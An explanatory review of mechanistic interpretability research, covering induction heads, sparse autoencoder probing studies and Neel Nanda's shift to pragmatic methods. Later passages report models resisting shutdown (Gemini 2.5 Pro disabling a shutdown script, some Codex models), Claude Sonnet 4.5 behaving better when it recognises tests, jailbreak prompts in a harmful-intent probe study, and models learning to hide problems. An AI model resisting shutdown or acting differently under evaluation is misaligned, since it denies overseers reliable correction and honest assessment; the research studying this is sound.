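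The Anthropic team reported the problem with SoLU in the same paper that introduced it. SoLU multiplies each neuron's activation by its share in a softmax, which exaggerates differences, so activations of 4 and 1 become about 3.8 and 0.05. The team hoped this would push each feature into its own neuron, and more neurons did become easy to interpret. But the model could still represent other features in the small activations, which a later normalisation step could scale back up. Nanda, who worked on the paper, writes in the 2024 list that "we thought we'd solved superposition, but actually it was just smuggled in". He recommends the paper mainly as a lesson in how easily an apparent success can mislead.

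### Did anything build on induction heads?

Nanda had a different complaint about the induction heads paper, which was that he thought nothing important had built on it. Olsson and colleagues had claimed that these heads do more than copy repeated text. They said that in both large and small models, the heads play a major role in in-context learning generally (a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt). In 2024 Nanda still recommended a close reading of the argument that the heads also help with translation and learning from examples.

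Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested that claim in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Adding those outputs to a model's activations can make it do the task without useful examples. The two kinds are mostly different heads, but function vector heads also tend to score fairly high on induction, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one kind to the other.

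To separate the effects of induction heads and function vector heads, the researchers disabled heads of one kind while leaving the strongest heads of the other kind alone. For each of 19 language tasks, they gave the models ten examples followed by a new question. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the effects of disabling the two kinds grew with model size.

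Olsson and colleagues had instead measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt found that, by that measure, induction heads matter more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. The original result therefore holds for that measure but does not extend to learning tasks from examples, which is what most researchers mean by in-context learning.

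Induction may still matter during training. In the seven models whose training Yin and Steinhardt followed, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function vector heads after about 16,000. Many function vector heads began as induction heads, but the reverse did not occur. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one, but they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

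*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes training of roughly that kind. Its 1-billion- and 2.8-billion-parameter models are trained on text in which induction cannot predict the next token, so that researchers can study other in-context learning separately. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) attributes a smaller role to induction heads. Disabling the strongest induction head significantly reduced copying in three small models but had little or no clear effect in the GPT-2 family, and disabling the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage.

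Researchers have therefore built on the paper since Nanda's verdict, though much of their work limits its main claim. Nanda himself questioned another well-known result, that induction heads form at about the same time in models of every size. He called it "somewhat overblown" because his preliminary experiments suggested that the timing depends on the learning rate and on how the model encodes position.

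### Grokking and the standard of rigour

Nanda passed the same verdict on his own grokking paper, whose great strength was how completely it explained a network. To add a and b modulo p, the network represents each number by sines and cosines, as if it were an angle on a circle. It combines them using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/p. The score is highest when c equals a + b modulo p. The explanation also showed why the network seemed to generalise suddenly, long after it had memorised its training examples: the circuit had been developing gradually before its effect on test performance became visible.

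Jason Gross disputed that this work was uniquely rigorous. He cited *The Clock and the Pizza*, which found that networks trained on the same addition task can learn a different algorithm, and his own work on compact proofs, which turns an explanation of a small model into a mathematical guarantee about its performance. Another reader asked whether *The Clock and the Pizza* was important work that built on the grokking paper. Nanda said it was nice but below his bar, so his verdict does not mean that the grokking paper had no successors.

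### Indirect object identification and narrow circuits

The IOI paper had more influence on the work Nanda valued. In the sentence about John, Mary and the bag, some heads in GPT-2 Small detect that "John" has appeared twice. A second group passes this information to the end of the sentence and steers attention away from "John". A third group, the name movers, attends to "Mary" and copies it. The circuit uses more than two dozen of the model's 144 attention heads. Some of these make the right answer less likely, and others are backups that take over when researchers disable the main name movers.

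Later projects explained some of these oddities. The copy suppression paper found that when earlier layers are about to predict a word already in the text, one of the opposing heads lowers that word's score. Removing everything else the head seemed to do preserved about 77% of its effect. Other researchers found that models also compensate for disabled components on ordinary text, which complicates any experiment that measures a component's importance by deleting it.

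Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether the approach would work on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They studied only the last step in answering multiple-choice questions, in which the model turns an answer it has already found into the right letter. According to the 2024 list, nothing fundamental broke, but the work was slow and painful. Some heads had oddly specific functions, such as passing on the letter only if the correct answer was C.

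Nanda does not explain why he saw little value in more manual studies of this kind on small models, but the Chinchilla result suggests a reason. Size alone did not make the method fail, so another small example would show little about whether it works, and labour was now the larger obstacle. He especially wanted researchers to automate circuit interpretation, and he still thought IOI-style analysis might help if applied to a problem such as deception.

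Nanda notes in the same section that studying a circuit on a narrow set of prompts can also give a wrong idea of what its parts do elsewhere. In the skip-trigram debate, the Anthropic co-author described an early attempt to explain how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic prompts. He found promising patterns, but on the full range of training text the same components often mainly did other things.

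## Sparse autoencoders after the 2024 list, and Nanda's own account

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a possible way around the problem of components that do several unrelated jobs. Nanda gave them eight entries in the 2024 list, all less than a year old. He wrote that if SAEs were as useful as researchers thought, they should beat existing methods "in a fair fight on at least some real-world tasks". He and his colleagues published such comparisons in 2025, and simpler methods usually did better.

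### What the 2024 papers had shown

*Towards Monosemanticity* found interpretable features in a one-layer model. Nanda's main criticism was that the result was less surprising in such a small model. With only one layer, the neurons' output feeds almost directly into the next-token scores through a linear step, so one would expect the features to be linear too. He thought later work on larger models had addressed this concern.

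For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was close to the best models of the time. Some of the features were quite abstract. For example, one that responded to unsafe code also responded to pictures of browser warnings about insecure web pages. Anthropic also released a demonstration called Golden Gate Claude, in which strongly amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model constantly bring up the bridge. Nanda noticed many people concluding from this demonstration that they needed an SAE to steer a model. He warned that the paper does not show that SAEs steer better than simple steering vectors, or even prompting. He thinks it shows only that the features are real enough to affect what the model computes.

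In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Sam Marks and colleagues built circuits out of SAE features instead of whole attention heads or neurons. They also took a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and reduced its reliance on gender by removing the features that seemed to be about gender. Nanda found this particularly exciting because it looked like the start of a practical use for SAEs.

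Most of the other entries were about building or measuring SAEs. Gated SAEs, from Nanda's team, reconstructed activations about as well as earlier designs with half as many active units. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scaled top-k SAEs to GPT-4, though Nanda had the impression, which he had not checked properly, that the features were not very interpretable. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and colleagues tested SAEs on the indirect object task, where researchers already knew roughly which features to expect. Even there, they could not rule out having missed something, such as the gender of the names.

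By mid-2024, there was good evidence that SAEs found real structure in models, but only the work on gender bias came close to the contest Nanda had in mind.

### SAE probes on 113 tasks

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), with Nanda as senior author, tested whether SAEs make better probes. The team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical and whether an athlete plays basketball. The probes answered from the activations of Google's Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text.

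To build an SAE probe, the researchers ran the training examples through an SAE and computed, for each unit i,

d_i = |average of f_i over "yes" examples − average of f_i over "no" examples|

They kept the 16 or 128 units with the largest differences and fitted a linear classifier to those alone. They hoped a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data, especially when the data was scarce or poor.

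The researchers imagined a practitioner with a toolkit of five standard methods, including ordinary linear probes and small neural networks. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data and scores it on separate test data. SAEs are useful if adding them to the toolkit raises the test score. The researchers chose this procedure because trying many SAE probes and reporting the best one would have favoured SAEs through luck. The procedure fails if the validation data is misleading, so in two of the conditions they compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe.

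| Condition | What the researchers varied | Comparison | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | Nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAEs | Slightly worse |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit with and without SAEs | No average gain |
| Unbalanced data | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | Toolkit with and without SAEs | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | SAE probe against linear probe | No average gain |
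| Changed prompts | Eight tasks with altered test texts, some in another language | SAE probe against linear probe | Often worse |

One SAE unit failed when the prompts changed language. In English, it detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the unit did not respond to the French phrase at all. The unit, which had looked like a feature for living rooms, mostly detected the English words.

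The choice of baseline also affected the results. An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each unit's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baseline probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added baseline probes that could use the whole prompt too, the share fell to 8.7%.

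SAEs did help the team find mistakes in its data. One unit seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, but its activations repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and the labels were often wrong in those cases. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. An ordinary linear probe could also reveal the problem, although the SAE unit did considerably better on the mislabelled sentences.

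Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, including the gated and top-k designs that Nanda had recommended. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. Improvements in how efficiently SAEs reconstruct activations had therefore not clearly made them more useful for probing. Probing is only one possible use of SAEs, and they point out that even a perfect set of features might offer only a small advantage in it.

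### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to AI safety. They wanted to detect prompts that ask for something harmful, whether or not the model would refuse. They expected SAE probes to do best on unfamiliar prompts, for much the same reason as Kantamneni and colleagues.

To make the task hard, they added jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's refusals) to some harmful requests. They also wrote harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as one that quotes a harmful request but asks only how many words the request contains. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other datasets, with different jailbreaks and different harmless tasks, such as repeating a text in capitals.

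On the same scale as before, an ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes on a single SAE unit could not fit the training data. Probes on about 20 units did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the original SAEs' reconstructions of the activations, its score fell by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

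Again, the SAEs were better at revealing problems with the data. One of the units that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks. The team then realised that only the harmless examples contained questions, and corrected the imbalance before the final test. The correction also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut, so the final scores somewhat understate what the SAEs contributed.

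One reader thought the comparison was unfair because a linear probe learns the labels' definition of harm, while the model may use a slightly different concept. An SAE that correctly found the model's concept would then score worse than the probe. The reader suggested testing instead whether SAEs could predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse. Smith and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, that harmful intent is a fuzzy idea that depends on the labellers' values, but found it hard to reconcile with how well the linear probe worked on unfamiliar prompts.

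The team did not think this result alone was enough to change its research direction. But other groups had also reported that SAEs performed worse than simpler methods at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, while clear successes were few and mostly in niche settings. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it.

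Marks replied in the comments that this was a big change only for people who had expected SAEs to describe a model completely and accurately. He had always treated them as a rough tool. He was impressed by his own gender-bias result because it showed that SAEs could remove a known bias without any data that separated gender from profession. He conceded that a simple token-deletion method also did well, which showed that the task was easier than he had expected and made him less confident that his approach would work on harder ones. He still expected problems for which nobody could collect the right data, such as telling a model that reports its own beliefs from one that reports what people want to hear. Another commenter doubted that such cases would come up often if researchers put as much effort into the data as into interpretability.

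### The pragmatic turn

Nanda had already changed his mind about the prospects of mechanistic interpretability by July 2025, when he recorded an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. The host, Wiblin, summarised the change as a move from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". Nanda also called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple and boring but effective.

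In December 2025, his team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering and now wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. It would try the simplest methods first and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for safety goals for future ones.

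SAEs are the main example of what the team thinks it did wrong. It spent much of 2024 trying to reduce reconstruction error for a given number of active units. The team now says this taught it little about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable account of any activation, which was why it had started working on them. Zero error would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error meant for the usefulness of an SAE. The team thinks it learned far more from tasks such as probing.

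The team still recommends SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for. In one project it supervised, researchers studying hallucinations found SAE units that seemed to track whether the model could recall facts about the person or thing in the prompt. Steering with these units could make the model invent an answer instead of replying that it didn't know, or give that reply to an easy question. The team thinks researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset for it.

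The team thinks complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach, for several reasons. SAE error shows no sign of going away, and it is not just interference between known features, because larger SAEs find new concepts in what smaller ones left over. Models also compensate for disabled components. Newer systems write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so explaining a single prediction covers much less of what they do. The team does not rule out success with enough time, but regards full reverse-engineering as one bet among several.

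### Steering moves up

The December post opens with an example of steering. Anthropic's alignment tests had found a misalignment rate of 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and choosing the most ethical action in them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Nanda's team admits that in 2024 it would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier.

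This is strong evidence that a simple method can be useful on a current model, but the 8% figure is less certain. The vector might have caused some of the misbehaviour because it contained related ideas. Nanda's team doubts this but says researchers should check for it. The team also considers today's alignment tests highly contrived.

The result bears out Nanda's warning about Golden Gate Claude. In 2024, however, he had left steering vectors in the Bonus section because he considered them not quite mechanistic interpretability. When a reader argued in the comments that steering deserved to be taken more seriously, he replied that SAEs were better evidence that models represent features as directions, and more interesting to focus on. He already saw some practical value in steering. One Bonus entry, from his MATS programme, had found a single direction that controls whether a chat model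 refuses harmful requests, and he called this one of the more compelling real-world uses of model internals.

The December post no longer treats the boundary as important. It defines mechanistic interpretability as using a model's internals to understand its behaviour, then proposes that researchers in the field should do anything that involves either internals or understanding. That includes steering, which uses internals, and reading a model's written reasoning, which can help explain its behaviour. In one case, the written reasoning was all the team needed to find an explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, and the team suspected from its reasoning that it was confused by conflicting instructions. It always complied once the prompt said that shutdown came first, though the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still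 occasionally resisted with such a prompt.

### Circuit tracing and the case for ambition

Anthropic's circuit tracing work, published in 2025, grew out of transcoders, a method on the 2024 list. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Researchers can therefore replace the layer with a transcoder and trace how one feature affects another without going through neurons that each take part in many features. Nanda wrote in 2024 that transcoders made circuit analysis much easier. But his MATS researchers still could not read circuits directly from the weights, because many features that looked connected never occurred together.

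Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature can contribute to the outputs of several layers, to graph the features that led to a particular answer. Nanda's team counts one finding from this work, that models plan ahead, among the field's real successes.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's SAE paper on the 2024 list, counts circuit tracing as part of the ambitious programme that Nanda's team had moved away from. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) says circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on frontier models. He defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, partly because future systems may be very different from current ones, and researchers who do not know why a safety method works cannot tell when it will stop working.

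Gao also argues that ambitious research does have ways to measure progress. For example, researchers can replace a model's activations with what their explanation predicts and see how much worse the model performs. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker ones. As evidence of progress, he points to his team's work on models with very few connections. These models use around half a dozen neurons and attention channels to perform tasks about as complex as indirect object identification, whereas each head in the GPT-2 Small circuit for that task has 64 channels. But his team trained those models specially to be interpretable, and it has yet to show that the approach can explain existing models.

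One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because a model contains more detail than any person can hold in mind. The commenter saw little reason to call the goal ambitious instead of pragmatic if it is only to explain models better than simple methods do. Another commenter defended ambitious work, arguing that training a model against a simple warning signal may teach it to hide the problem, while a deeper understanding might let researchers fix the cause.

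One critic of the pragmatic post argued that the most important discoveries come from curiosity and that nobody can predict their uses, let alone within ten years. The post partly accepts this and says that some of the field should do such research, but predicts that researchers will do too much of it because they enjoy it. David Bau wrote a separate reply, *In Defense of Curiosity*. Another commenter worried that proxy tasks could favour methods that work only on today's models. For example, forcing a model to begin its answer with "My secret is" may reveal secrets now but fail on a model that can recognise the trick.

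Later in December, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argued that both camps were right about something important but had also missed something. The limits of SAEs were also a starting point for *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford. It cites Olah for the point that not all SAE units correspond to interpretable and useful features, and suggests either finding a different way to break down activations or letting people question and edit models in ordinary language.

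### Nanda's newer guide and his review of the list

Nanda's guide for newcomers, which he updated in September 2025, is the closest thing to a third version of the list. It focuses more on learning to do research than on which papers to read. He tells newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics before starting small projects, and warns against reading papers for months before writing any code.

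Nanda now counts linear probes among the essential techniques, along with activation patching and finding the texts that most strongly activate a component. He considers SAEs essential too, but newcomers only need to know how to use one, not train one. Steering vectors are optional, though he sets building one as an exercise. He describes small improvements to SAEs as a fad that is nearly over and includes some of his own papers in that criticism. He exempts Anthropic-style circuit tracing, substantially different ways of finding features, and projects that use SAEs to investigate something mysterious.

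Nanda also reviewed the 2024 list in a comment beneath it. He mentions a year and a half of progress since he wrote the list, which dates the comment to around the end of 2025. He was pleased with the list, thought it had helped many people, and felt that even a year of use justified the few hours it had taken. But he wrote that it "direly needs an update" because of that progress and because his own thoughts on interpretability had changed. He had not found time to update it. The 2022 list has a notice that it is out of date, with a link to its replacement, but on 1 December 2026 the 2024 list still had no such notice.
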